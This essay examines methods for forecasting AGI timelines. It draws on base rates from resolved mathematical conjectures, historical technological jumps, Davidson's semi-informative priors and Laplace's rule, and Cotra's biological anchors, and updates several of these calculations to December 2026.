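Conjectures are easier to date because a mathematician usually poses one in print, in fixed words, and others check any proposed solution. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal 2020) describes the data set that Davidson used. In 2014, AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and resolved. It updated the list in 2020. Because many were still open, the group used the Kaplan-Meier estimator and then fitted an exponential curve to the result.

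The published summary gives a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of the conjectures are still open a century after somebody posed them. The yearly chance of a solution is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by the half-life, or about 1 in 144. Davidson's figure of 1 in 170 is lower because the summary rounds the half-life. The fitted curve has a half-life of 117 years, which gives 1 in 169.

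An exponential curve also implies that a conjecture that has been open for two centuries is as likely to be resolved next year as one posed last week. This is a little surprising, because if some conjectures are much harder than others, the easy ones should be resolved first and the rate should drop as the hard ones remain. Bergal reports a close fit, but it leaves out the last point, at 750 years, because the share still open was zero, which has no logarithm.

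Bergal lists biases in the sample that would skew the estimate in different directions. People may remember an old conjecture because somebody solved it, and they are more likely to remember one solved recently. Both would make solutions look quicker than they are. But especially hard conjectures may also be more famous, which would make solutions look slower. Bergal adds that the latter hundred years of the data contain few points. So it is hard to say whether the true rate for all conjectures is higher or lower than 1 in 169.

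Even a problem labeled "open" may already have been solved. Since 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom has kept a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left more than a thousand of them in papers and letters. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that two young enthusiasts announced on Christmas morning 2025 that an AI model had solved one. A few hours later another user found that Erdős had settled it in 1977. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 conjectures marked as open on the site, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. A data set would record each problem with a forgotten solution as unsolved, which makes mathematics look slower than it was.

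### AI and the conjectures in 2026

When AI Impacts last updated its list, the solvers were people, sometimes with help from computers. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about points in a plane. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that the Jacobian conjecture was false, and credited Anthropic's model Claude Fable. The conjecture says that if a map built from polynomials meets a simple condition on its derivatives, another polynomial map can undo it. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checked the example by computer. A mathematician quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* thought it was probably the biggest conjecture in which AI had so far played a significant role.

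Four months later, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of a far more famous problem, the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, about the distribution of prime numbers. It was one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, which The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* had described as recently as August as no closer for AI than for people. The newsletter Understanding AI reported the proof in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann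 Hypothesis* (2026).

The main problem with adding these to the data as solutions after 80, 87 and 167 years and calculating a new rate is that the comparison cases are no longer independent of what we are trying to forecast. The dates also need some care. Fortune (2026) counts the Jacobian conjecture from 1939, while Smithsonian Magazine goes back to a proposal by Ludwig Kraus in 1884, which would make it 142 years old rather than 87.

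A base rate from mathematical conjectures is useful for forecasting AI because it comes from a different field. If conjectures are being solved faster because AI has improved, the higher rate is an indirect measure of AI progress rather than independent evidence from mathematics. A forecaster who uses it to predict AGI and also extrapolates AI's own trends will count the same progress twice.

The number of famous conjectures resolved in 2026 doesn't prove much by itself. The 129 conjectures in the prediction-market question *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* come from the open problems in Wikipedia's list of conjectures in August 2025. If each conjecture had the old 1 in 169 chance of being resolved in a given year, mathematicians should resolve about 0.76 of them annually. At least two, the Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, were resolved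 in 2026, but at the old rate two or more would be resolved by chance in about one year in six.

How AI solves problems is better evidence of a change. In May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, a second DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. At the old rate for famous conjectures, nine solutions would take about four years. Erdős problems are often obscure, so this comparison overstates the agent's achievement, but a team can repeat such a run whenever it has a better model and some money. Calendar years of human effort are no longer a good measure of how much work a problem has received.

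Human effort has changed as well. Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates that he solved a few dozen Erdős problems over his career, has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI solves them. Other results are hard to credit to either people or AI. Soon after the unit distance result, Bloom and three colleagues disproved a version of another Erdős conjecture, on sums and products of numbers, using related techniques they had learned from an AI proof. Their counterexample settles the question for real numbers but not for integers, so a data set would need a rule for whether to count the conjecture as resolved.

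The simplest solution is to end the data at the close of 2025 and count every conjecture still open then as unresolved. The Riemann hypothesis would be recorded as open after 166 years, and the Jacobian conjecture as open after 86. Like Davidson's 1 in 170, the result estimates how fast people resolved famous conjectures before AI could do much of the work. It is still a fair description of the past, but a worse guide to AI research today because AI systems do some of that research too.

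### Sudden jumps in technology

AI Impacts collected another set of cases to find out how often a technology leaps ahead of its trend. These cases help a forecaster judge how far to trust a forecast that continues a smooth trend. They cannot give a first-trial probability for AGI, because they measure the size of a leap and not how long people worked toward a goal.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity had been growing by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If it is 800 today, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, so the jump counts as 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump substantial if it exceeded ten years, large if it was at least a hundred, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point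 departed from it.

The group studied 38 trends in 21 areas and found 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust. Some events caused jumps in several trends, so the 88 jumps came from 63 events, and the 14 came from ten. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes those ten events, which include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

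The size of a technological jump depends on what the forecaster measures and which past trend they compare it with. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic took 16 hours to send 98 words, which was a huge advance for short messages, but a ship was still faster for anything over about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons made no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been growing along a steeper curve, which fits the naval data better.

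Grace also shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further year by year after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. The first one that did was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, so the record for crossing the ocean jumped once aeroplanes had enough range. Someone who had followed their speed and range could have predicted the jump.

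Unlike Davidson's list of achievements, this survey reports the cases without a jump. Penicillin caused no jump in the trend of deaths from syphilis. Chess programs' ratings had no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018, and image recognition had none in 2012, when the program AlexNet won the field's main competition. Because AI Impacts kept such cases, it could calculate that 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large and robust jump. On average, a trend had one such jump per thousand years, though some trends include long early periods with very poor data.

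The selection problem remains, in a milder form. AI Impacts (2019) started from around ninety suggestions of changes that might have been sudden, many of them answers to questions on Facebook and Quora. People don't suggest technologies that improved quietly, so the group treats its 32 percent as a loose upper limit. A separate survey of fifty technologies, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in twelve. It assumes that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave four in fifty, or 8 percent.

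## Turning a base rate into a probability of AGI by a given year

Davidson's best guess of 1 in 300 is the chance of success in the first year of trying. By the end of 2020, AI researchers had been trying for 64 years. To get a probability of AGI by some date, a forecaster has to decide how far those failed years should lower the yearly chance, then combine the chances for each year from then until that date.

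### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, covers anything that either happens or fails to happen in a series of trials. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

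Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains the formula with billiard balls. Someone rolls a ball along a table, notes where it stops, and then rolls n more, calling each one a success if it stops to the left of the first. An observer in the next room hears only "left" or "right", so to them the first ball's position is the unknown chance of success, and it could be anywhere. The n + 1 balls on the table leave n + 2 gaps, counting the two ends, and the next ball is equally likely to stop in any of them. If s balls lie to the left of the first, then s + 1 of the gaps do too, so the chance that the next ball is a success is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

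To apply the rule to AGI, Davidson counts each year of research as a trial. He starts in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 trials and no successes, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/66. The chance of getting through all sixteen years to the end of 2036 without it was

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80 percent

That leaves a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

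Laplace's rule gives absurd results for the early years, although this figure looks reasonable. Before any trial, the rule gives a 1/2 chance of success, so the researchers at Dartmouth in 1956 should have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year and a 10/11, or 91 percent, chance of arriving within ten. Ambitious research hardly ever succeeds that fast. The excess optimism of 1956 also carries over to 2020, because the rule lowers the probability only for the years that have passed without AGI and doesn't account for the fact that hard projects usually take decades.

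The answer also depends on the length of a trial. If each trial lasts two years, the chance of AGI in the first decade falls to 83 percent, and if it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99 percent. Two researchers at Epoch, Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, illustrate the problem with a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 33 percent. A colleague who treats it as ten yearly trials gets 48 percent. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50 percent, and they recommend using this limit. After T years without a success, the chance of at least one in the next t years is then

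t / (T + t)

For AGI this gives 16/80, or 20 percent again. The new formula removes the arbitrary choice of unit but is still optimistic. After one failed year, for example, it gives even odds of success in the next. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule works badly when the record is still short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. They recommend an approach like Davidson's for such cases.

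The choice of rule matters much less when there are many past successes. Chile had fourteen earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more between 1906 and 2022. Their formula gives a 56 percent chance of another before 2030, and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives about 60 percent. AGI has no past successes, so its estimated probability depends mostly on the forecaster's starting assumption.

### Starting from a lower chance

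Laplace's formula gives the same result as adding two imaginary trials to the real ones, one a success and the other a failure. Statisticians call these virtual observations. Davidson keeps the one virtual success but adds more virtual failures. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, he starts with one virtual success and N − 1 virtual failures. After n real failures the record holds one success in N + n trials, so the chance for the next year is

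1 / (N + n)

The chance of failing in each of the next k years is a product in which nearly everything cancels, as it did above, and leaves (N + n − 1) / (N + n + k − 1). The chance of success within k more years is therefore

k / (N + n + k − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. With N = 300, 64 years without success and 16 years to go, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16 / (300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or 4.2 percent. The next table compares this with other starting points. The figures of 1/100 and 1/1,000 are the ends of the range Davidson drew from his reference classes.

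| First-trial probability | AGI in first 10 years | Yearly chance after 64 failures | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 1/1,064 | 1.5% |

Under Laplace's rule, 64 years of failure cut the yearly chance of AGI by a factor of 33, but they lower a starting estimate of 1/300 only to 1/364. Somebody who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from its absence after a few decades. So the sceptics' argument that researchers have tried for ages and got nowhere has little force except against people who expected quick success. Davidson concludes that a forecast well below 5 percent has to come mainly from an initial belief that AGI would be extremely hard.

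The number of virtual successes determines how fast the yearly chance of AGI falls as years pass without it. If the chance starts at 1/N, then after n years without AGI it is 1 / (N + n/v), where v is the number of virtual successes. For example, if the chance starts at 1/100, fifty years without AGI lower it to 1/150 with one virtual success, to 1/105 with ten, and to 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson thought the drop to 1/600 far too large, since fifty years of failure would not much surprise someone who expected to wait about a century. He prefers a value between a half and one. At N = 300, using a half instead of one lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2 to 3.6 percent.

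The starting date matters about as little, within reason. Starting in 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy roughly as much computing power as a human brain may use, raises the forecast to 4.8 percent. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have tried to automate their work since ancient times, cuts it to 0.2 percent, but only if a Bronze Age year was as likely to produce AGI as a year of modern research. When Davidson weights the earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress, all the time before 1956 counts as 139 to 220 modern years, and the forecast is about 3 percent.

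### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is a poor measure of effort in a field that is growing quickly. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1 percent increase in total researcher-years as a trial. On this measure, going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years counts for as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. He chose percentages because his uncertainty about how much work AGI would take spanned several factors of ten. Counting every researcher-year equally would concentrate the probability in a few decades, and he thought nobody in 1956 had grounds for doing that.

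He estimated from the number of published papers that AI research was growing by about 11 percent a year. Research in the United States had grown by 4.3 percent a year since 1930, and he took this as the pace of an ordinary field. At those rates, each calendar year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years of failure then count as about 159, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40. The formula gives 40 / (300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8 percent, nearly double the calendar figure. The extra failures lower the yearly chance, but the extra future trials more than offset this.

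The growth rate is uncertain because none of Davidson's sources reported how fast the number of AI researchers was growing. He inferred it from head counts in single years, conference attendance and published papers, which implied rates from 3 to 21 percent a year. At N = 300, those rates would give forecasts from 3 to 11 percent.

The other measure is compute, the amount of computation used to train an AI system. Each 1 percent increase in the largest amount anyone has used counts as a trial. Davidson used an OpenAI study of image recognition to put compute and research on one scale. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given result 44-fold, or about five and a half halvings, while the total amount of AI research had roughly doubled. He therefore treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. On that scale, a tenfold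 increase in compute is equivalent to about eleven ordinary years of research.

He starts with one dollar's worth of computation in 1956. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by a factor of a hundred billion, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million on computation for its language model GPT-3. Together these increased computation by nearly 18 orders of magnitude, equivalent to about 193 ordinary years of failure. For 2036 he assumes that the price will fall another hundredfold. The forecast would then be 7 percent if the largest training run cost $100 million, and about 12 percent if it cost $100 billion.

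His overall figure for compute was higher, at 15 percent, because he averaged this method with three others based on the computation in a human brain or in the whole of evolution. Two of those three start counting failures only when a training run uses more computation than a brain performs in two weeks. AI developers had only recently passed that point by 2020, so there were hardly any failures.

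### How Davidson reached 8 percent

Davidson combined the three ways of counting trials with a fourth possibility, that AGI is impossible, and weighted all four by intuition. He also chose deliberately cautious and bold versions of every input to show how much these choices matter.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start of the clock | 1956 | Mostly 1956 | Mostly 2000 or later |
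| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Largest training run in 2036 | Not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

These are the weights for 1956. Each year without AGI then shifts weight away from the versions under which it was likely to come soonest and toward the others, including the possibility that AGI can't be built. As a result, a forecaster who initially expects AGI sooner can end up more pessimistic. Suppose a forecaster starts with 20 percent on "impossible" and uses calendar years for the rest. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the weight on "impossible" grows to 29 percent by 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3 percent. With a first-trial probability of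 1/10, the weight grows to 67 percent and the chance is 5.9 percent.

Laplace's rule doesn't allow for this, because it treats every success rate as equally likely beforehand. Arbital makes the same criticism of the sunrise calculation. Even in Laplace's day, "the sun always rises" and "the sun never rises" deserved special weight.

Epoch AI reads Davidson's central curve as giving AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving by about 2044 and a 50 percent chance only after 2100. Its visual guide also mistakenly gives his first-trial probability as 4 percent, which is roughly the chance of AGI by 2036 when the first-trial probability is 1/300. A first-trial probability of 4 percent would make the chance by 2036 about 15 percent.

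### The same calculation in December 2026

This calculation assumes that nobody has built software that meets the definition used here, although some company leaders say that AGI already exists. Counting 2026 as another failed year gives 70 failures, with ten years left until the end of 2036. The calendar rule with N = 300 then gives 10 / (300 + 70 + 10 − 1) = 10/379, or 2.6 percent. The forecast for 2036 has fallen by more than a third in six years, despite very fast progress in AI.

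Most of this fall is due to the shorter wait. The denominator is 379 in both years, while the numerator has dropped from 16 to 10. The chance of AGI within sixteen years was 16/379 in 2020 and is 16/385 now, for the span ending in 2042. Both round to 4.2 percent. The yearly chance has fallen from 1/364 to 1/370 because the rule lowers it slightly after each year without AGI.

The formula uses only one fact about AI, that nobody has built AGI yet. It counts 2026 as one failed trial, the same as 1974, regardless of what AI systems achieved in 2026. If progress had stopped after GPT-3, the forecast would still be 2.6 percent.

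This is even clearer in the median date. With N = 300, the formula reaches 50 percent after another N + n − 1 years. In 2020 that meant 363 years, or the year 2383. In 2026 it means 369 years, or 2395. Each year without AGI makes the median date two years later, however much AI improves, so a forecaster who relies on this rule will find AGI further away every year until it is built.

Davidson deliberately left out evidence of progress toward AGI because he wanted a starting point that people could then adjust. He described it as the view of someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only about the field's inputs and whether AGI existed. He acknowledged that the omission made his near-term forecasts too high in 2020, when AI systems were plainly not about to match people at everything. He suggested correcting for this by ruling out AGI in the next few years, and ruling it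 out up to 2025 lowered his central forecast for 2036 from 8.0 to 4.6 percent. That correction made sense in 2020, but by 2026 the evidence that the model omits mostly favors a higher probability, so 4.6 percent is a poor summary of what anyone should now believe. A forecaster still has to combine it with evidence of what AI systems can do.

If AGI did arrive in 2026, that would have been a surprise to a forecaster who applied the rule in 2020, and a much smaller surprise to one who applied it in 1956. In 2020 the calendar version gave a chance of 6/369, or 1.6 percent, that AGI would arrive by the end of 2026. In 1956 it would have given a chance of 70/369, or 19 percent, that AGI would arrive within 70 years.

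Counting compute may not solve the problem, even though spending on AI has grown so fast. Davidson's cautious assumption was that the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036, and his central assumption was $1 billion. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so spending passed the cautious figure about thirteen years early.

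Yet fast spending can lower the forecast. Each larger model that falls short of AGI counts as a batch of failed trials, even if it is far more capable than the last, so only further growth in compute can keep the forecast from falling. Suppose that a training run in 2026 had already cost $1 billion and that the price of computation had fallen on Davidson's schedule. On the scale used above, the growth in compute since 2020 would add about 34 ordinary years of failure. If spending then stayed at $1 billion until 2036, cheaper computation would add only another 14, and the chance of AGI in that time would be 2.5 percent. If spending rose to $100 billion instead, the chance would be 6.3 percent. The same method, applied in 2020 with spending reaching $1 billion by 2036, gives 8.8 percent.

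### Objections and replies

AGI could not have arrived in 1957, because researchers had to invent a great deal first. A model that makes the first year the most likely is therefore wrong about how the probability changes over time. Davidson agrees that the early figures are unrealistic. One of his answers is to start counting from a later year, such as 1966. Another is to assume that AGI requires several independent tasks, each with its own first-trial probability, and to keep the chance of finishing them all within a century at 25 percent, which is what N = 300 implies. The chance of AGI arriving in a given year is then very low at first and rises over several decades.

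This change raises the forecast for 2036 from 4.2 percent with one task to 5.4 percent with two and 6.9 percent with a hundred. Requiring more tasks should make AGI harder, but Davidson had fixed the chance of success in the first century, so any probability removed from the early decades moves to the later ones. The model also doesn't specify how many tasks remain, so there may be only one. If the forecaster knows that several remain, the probability is much lower. Under Laplace's rule, a task that remains unsolved after 64 years of effort has a 20 percent chance of being solved by 2036. The chance of solving two such tasks by then is 4 percent, and the chance of solving three is less than 1 percent, provided that progress on one tells us nothing about the others. That condition is doubtful in AI, because the same advances in training have improved many abilities at once.

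A related complaint is that the yearly chance cannot be constant. An academic who reviewed the report pointed out that if AGI needs three breakthroughs, the forecaster would have to recalculate after each one. A government hostile to AI research, or an attack by one country to stop another from getting AGI first, would also change the chance. The reviewer suspected that ten clever people could list many more such factors, and that the model did not properly account for those nobody had thought of.

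Davidson argues that the forecast depends mainly on how hard AGI seemed at the start, how much to learn from failure and how fast the inputs grow. He doesn't claim that the chance is constant, but he expects a different curve to change the forecast by less than a factor of two if those three things stay the same. For example, a forecaster who starts at 1/300 and learns nothing from failure gets 5.2 percent instead of 4.2 percent. Davidson admits that the argument isn't conclusive, and it assumes that the forecaster has no reason to single out any particular period. It therefore applies to a forecaster in 1956 who is unsure of the curve's shape, but not to one in 2026 who can see that the chance has risen.

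Another objection is that Davidson's method might give the same answer for a different target, such as a chess program at grandmaster level or an AI far beyond human ability. He replies that the inputs would differ, because other reference classes would be relevant and he would put a different weight on the target being impossible. The same reply covers the worry that his method would give a fair chance of somebody finding the philosopher's stone, because the search began much earlier, no serious field is working on it, and it is probably impossible. But he concedes that his judgments might not respond to a small change in the definition. This weakness matters, since small changes in definition now separate people who think AGI has arrived from people who expect it decades from now. A first-trial probability chosen by rough resemblance to other ambitious goals is too coarse to distinguish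 these targets.

Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens with a complaint about papers that scatter their key assumptions, so that readers have to dig for them. The complaint has some merit, since a reader who sees only "8 percent" would not know that it depends on a guess about training budgets in 2036 and on weights set by intuition. But Davidson did publish his inputs in a table, along with a tool that lets readers enter their own.

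The other reviewers worried more about what a single number leaves out. The two philosophers thought 7.3 percent, the figure in the version they saw, was far too precise for such vague inputs. The reviewer who raised the three breakthroughs called the report the most serious attempt at the question he had seen, but would not have bet money on its conclusions. He compared a coin known to be fair with a coin we know nothing about. We would give both a one-half probability of heads, but we should be much more confident in that figure for the fair coin. He would have kept the competing models separate and chosen the action with the smallest regret, meaning the smallest shortfall from what would have been the best choice.

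In his published reply, Davidson gave an example in which this could change a decision. Suppose that investing in AI safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Of five equally credible models, only one implies that AGI is near. Investing is then worth 3/5 on average and not investing is worth 1, so a decision maker who goes by the average will not invest. But not investing could turn out 2 worse than investing, if the one model is right, while investing could turn out at most 1 worse than not investing. A decision maker who wants to minimize the largest possible regret will therefore invest. Davidson left such choices out of the report because he wanted to begin with the simplest version of the analysis, and because comparing decision rules would have required him to estimate the value of each possible action for each date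 at which AGI might arrive.

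## Estimating difficulty from brains, evolution and flight

Forecasters can also estimate the difficulty of AI from nature, which has already produced both flight and intelligence. Each depends on a measurable resource, such as the power of a bird's muscles or the computation in a brain. If engineers need roughly as much of that resource as nature did, a forecaster can estimate when they will have enough. One case can be enough for this method, because it relies on a mechanism that the natural and artificial versions share rather than on a base rate from past goals. But the forecaster has to show that they do share the mechanism, and that a shortage of the resource is what holds engineers back.

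### Engines and bird muscle

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo imagines two people in the late 1800s arguing about flying machines. The optimist thinks an engine's power-to-weight ratio matters most, and that people will fly within a few years of building engines that match bird muscle. The sceptic replies that nobody knows how birds soar without flapping or steer without crashing, and that birds took billions of generations to evolve.

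Kokotajlo guessed that the optimist would have been right, and later had a research assistant collect figures on old engines. The engines' power-to-weight ratio rose over the years and reached that of bird muscle at about the time the Wright brothers flew in 1903. This suggests that somebody flew in that decade because engines had improved, and that the Wrights were first because of their skill.

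Power can also make up for a lack of knowledge. With an engine a hundred times as powerful for its weight, even a crude frame with a rotor at each end would fly. More designs work when power is plentiful, so people find a working one sooner. A bigger engine doesn't by itself make a bad design work, though, and Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would still have failed.

Kokotajlo uses this to answer people who think AGI must be far off because the brain is intricate and efficient. A brain ten times as large would need ten times the energy and make birth harder, and a childhood ten times as long would leave more time to be killed by predators. Evolution would therefore favour an economical, complicated brain even if a larger, simpler one could think just as well. Engineers don't face those limits. A sceptic who wants to show that some property of the brain puts AGI far away has to argue both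 that AGI needs the property and that researchers won't work out how to get it soon after they have enough computation.

One possible obstacle to building AI is the ability to learn from few examples, which people do much better than AI systems did when Kokotajlo wrote. He takes this seriously, but suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued equally well that energy efficiency and control in the air were obstacles to flight. Aeroplanes turned out not to need a bird's energy efficiency, and control was easier to achieve than it had looked.

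Kokotajlo calls the flight case weak evidence, which seems right. It is one case, and he would like to know whether other inventions with a natural counterpart followed the same pattern. His assistant couldn't find figures for many engines, and many of the weights for steam engines include the whole locomotive. A good engine was also not enough to fly. Samuel Langley's aeroplane had about four times the Wrights' power for its weight, but it crashed into the Potomac River nine days before they flew. This doesn't refute Kokotajlo's claim, which is about the decade, but it shows that the date could depend heavily on things other than the engine.

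### What computation would have to do

Moravec made a similar argument about computers in 1988. Yudkowsky (2021) recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that Moravec studied the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understand best, and estimated that a whole brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive with them. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow within a few years, unlike flight, which had followed good engines that quickly.

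Computation is comparable to the engine in the development of flight only if it is what researchers lack most, so that the missing ideas arrive soon after the computers do. The years after 2008 are evidence against this, at least for the amount of computation Moravec chose. More computation also has to make the remaining problem easier, and there is good evidence that it does, because larger neural networks trained for longer have kept improving.

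The hardest condition to meet is that the amount of a resource nature uses must indicate how much engineers will need. Birds and aeroplanes both stay up by pushing against air, so the same physics governs how much power each needs. Nobody knows of a comparable law relating the computation in a brain to the computation a machine needs to think equally well.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec had estimated what it takes to run a brain, whereas *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report written at Open Philanthropy, estimated what it would take to train an AI system. The report's target was transformative AI, which Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes describes as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future". This is a looser target than AGI, since a system could change the world that much while lacking some human abilities.

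Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) describes Cotra's method in three parts. Cotra estimated how much computation the training would need with 2020 algorithms, how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount, and how quickly developers could afford more computation. The forecast date is when developers can afford the required amount. Davidson calls the estimate of required computation the most subjective part.

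To estimate the requirement, Cotra used several natural quantities, or anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median operations needed, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | About 32 seconds of experience per example | 10³¹ | 20% |
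| Genome | As many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | About 9 hours per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | About a year per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | No estimate | 10% |

Most of the weight is on networks about as powerful as a brain. Cotra's central estimate was that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and she allowed the machine ten times as many because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. Such a network would have around 300 trillion parameters, the values that training adjusts, which is slightly fewer than the brain's connections between neurons. The cost of training it is

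operations per second × seconds of experience per example × number of examples

The number of examples grows with the number of parameters, at a rate she took from existing AI systems. At 10¹⁶ operations a second and 9 hours per example, her median of 3 × 10³⁴ operations implies about 100 trillion examples.

The number of seconds per example, which she calls the horizon length, was her biggest source of uncertainty. A system learning to predict the next word gets feedback immediately, while one learning to run a company might get no useful feedback for months. By this formula, going from half a minute per example to a year multiplies the computation needed for training by about a million.

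The lifetime anchor is the simplest to calculate. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for 32 years, or about a billion seconds, performs 10²⁴ operations. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, partly because a short investigation had found that artificial versions of natural things tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make, and partly because GPT-3 had needed about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. Some company could probably have afforded the resulting 10²⁷ operations already, so she ruled out the lowest amounts, which raised the median to 10²⁸, and gave the anchor little weight.

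For evolution, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 operations a second. If 10²¹ of these animals were alive at any time, together they performed 10²⁵ operations a second, or 10⁴¹ over 10¹⁶ seconds. She gave a 90 percent chance that this amount or less would be enough. She pointed out that AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, used less computation in training than all those animals performed in one second, yet could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons.

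The genome anchor assumes that engineers could search among compact designs, as evolution did. Cotra doubted this. She calculated that if a genome's worth of information were enough, training a system that could quickly learn new video games should have cost only about $2 million in 2020, but nobody had built one.

The other two parts of the forecast concern effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. She expected it to grow as chips got cheaper, companies spent more and better algorithms halved the necessary computation every two to three years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the resulting forecast was a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

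### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks no choice of anchor could have produced a useful date. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy very differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about it. For example, a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous number of things at once, while a chip can carry out a billion steps one after another in the same time.

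Yudkowsky thinks the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Only the available computing power has a graph that anyone can extend. Researchers rarely lose knowledge, so an estimate of the computing power needed will probably be too high if it is based on today's methods. He recalls someone calculating in about 2006 that evolution had used around 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain, and concluding that AGI was a long way off. Researchers then found ways to train neural networks with far less computation. He also noticed that Cotra's median was 30 years away, which fits a rule he credits to Charles Platt that forecasts always put AI 30 years away. This is a reason for suspicion but doesn't identify a mistake in the calculation.

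Yudkowsky's argument about watts proves less than he wants it to. Birds and aeroplanes also use energy very differently, and aeroplanes waste far more of it. Yet comparing their power-to-weight ratios would have given roughly the right date for flight, while comparing their energy efficiency would have given the wrong one. So a comparison of resources can work if the forecaster picks the resource that limits progress, but that resource is much easier to identify after somebody has succeeded.

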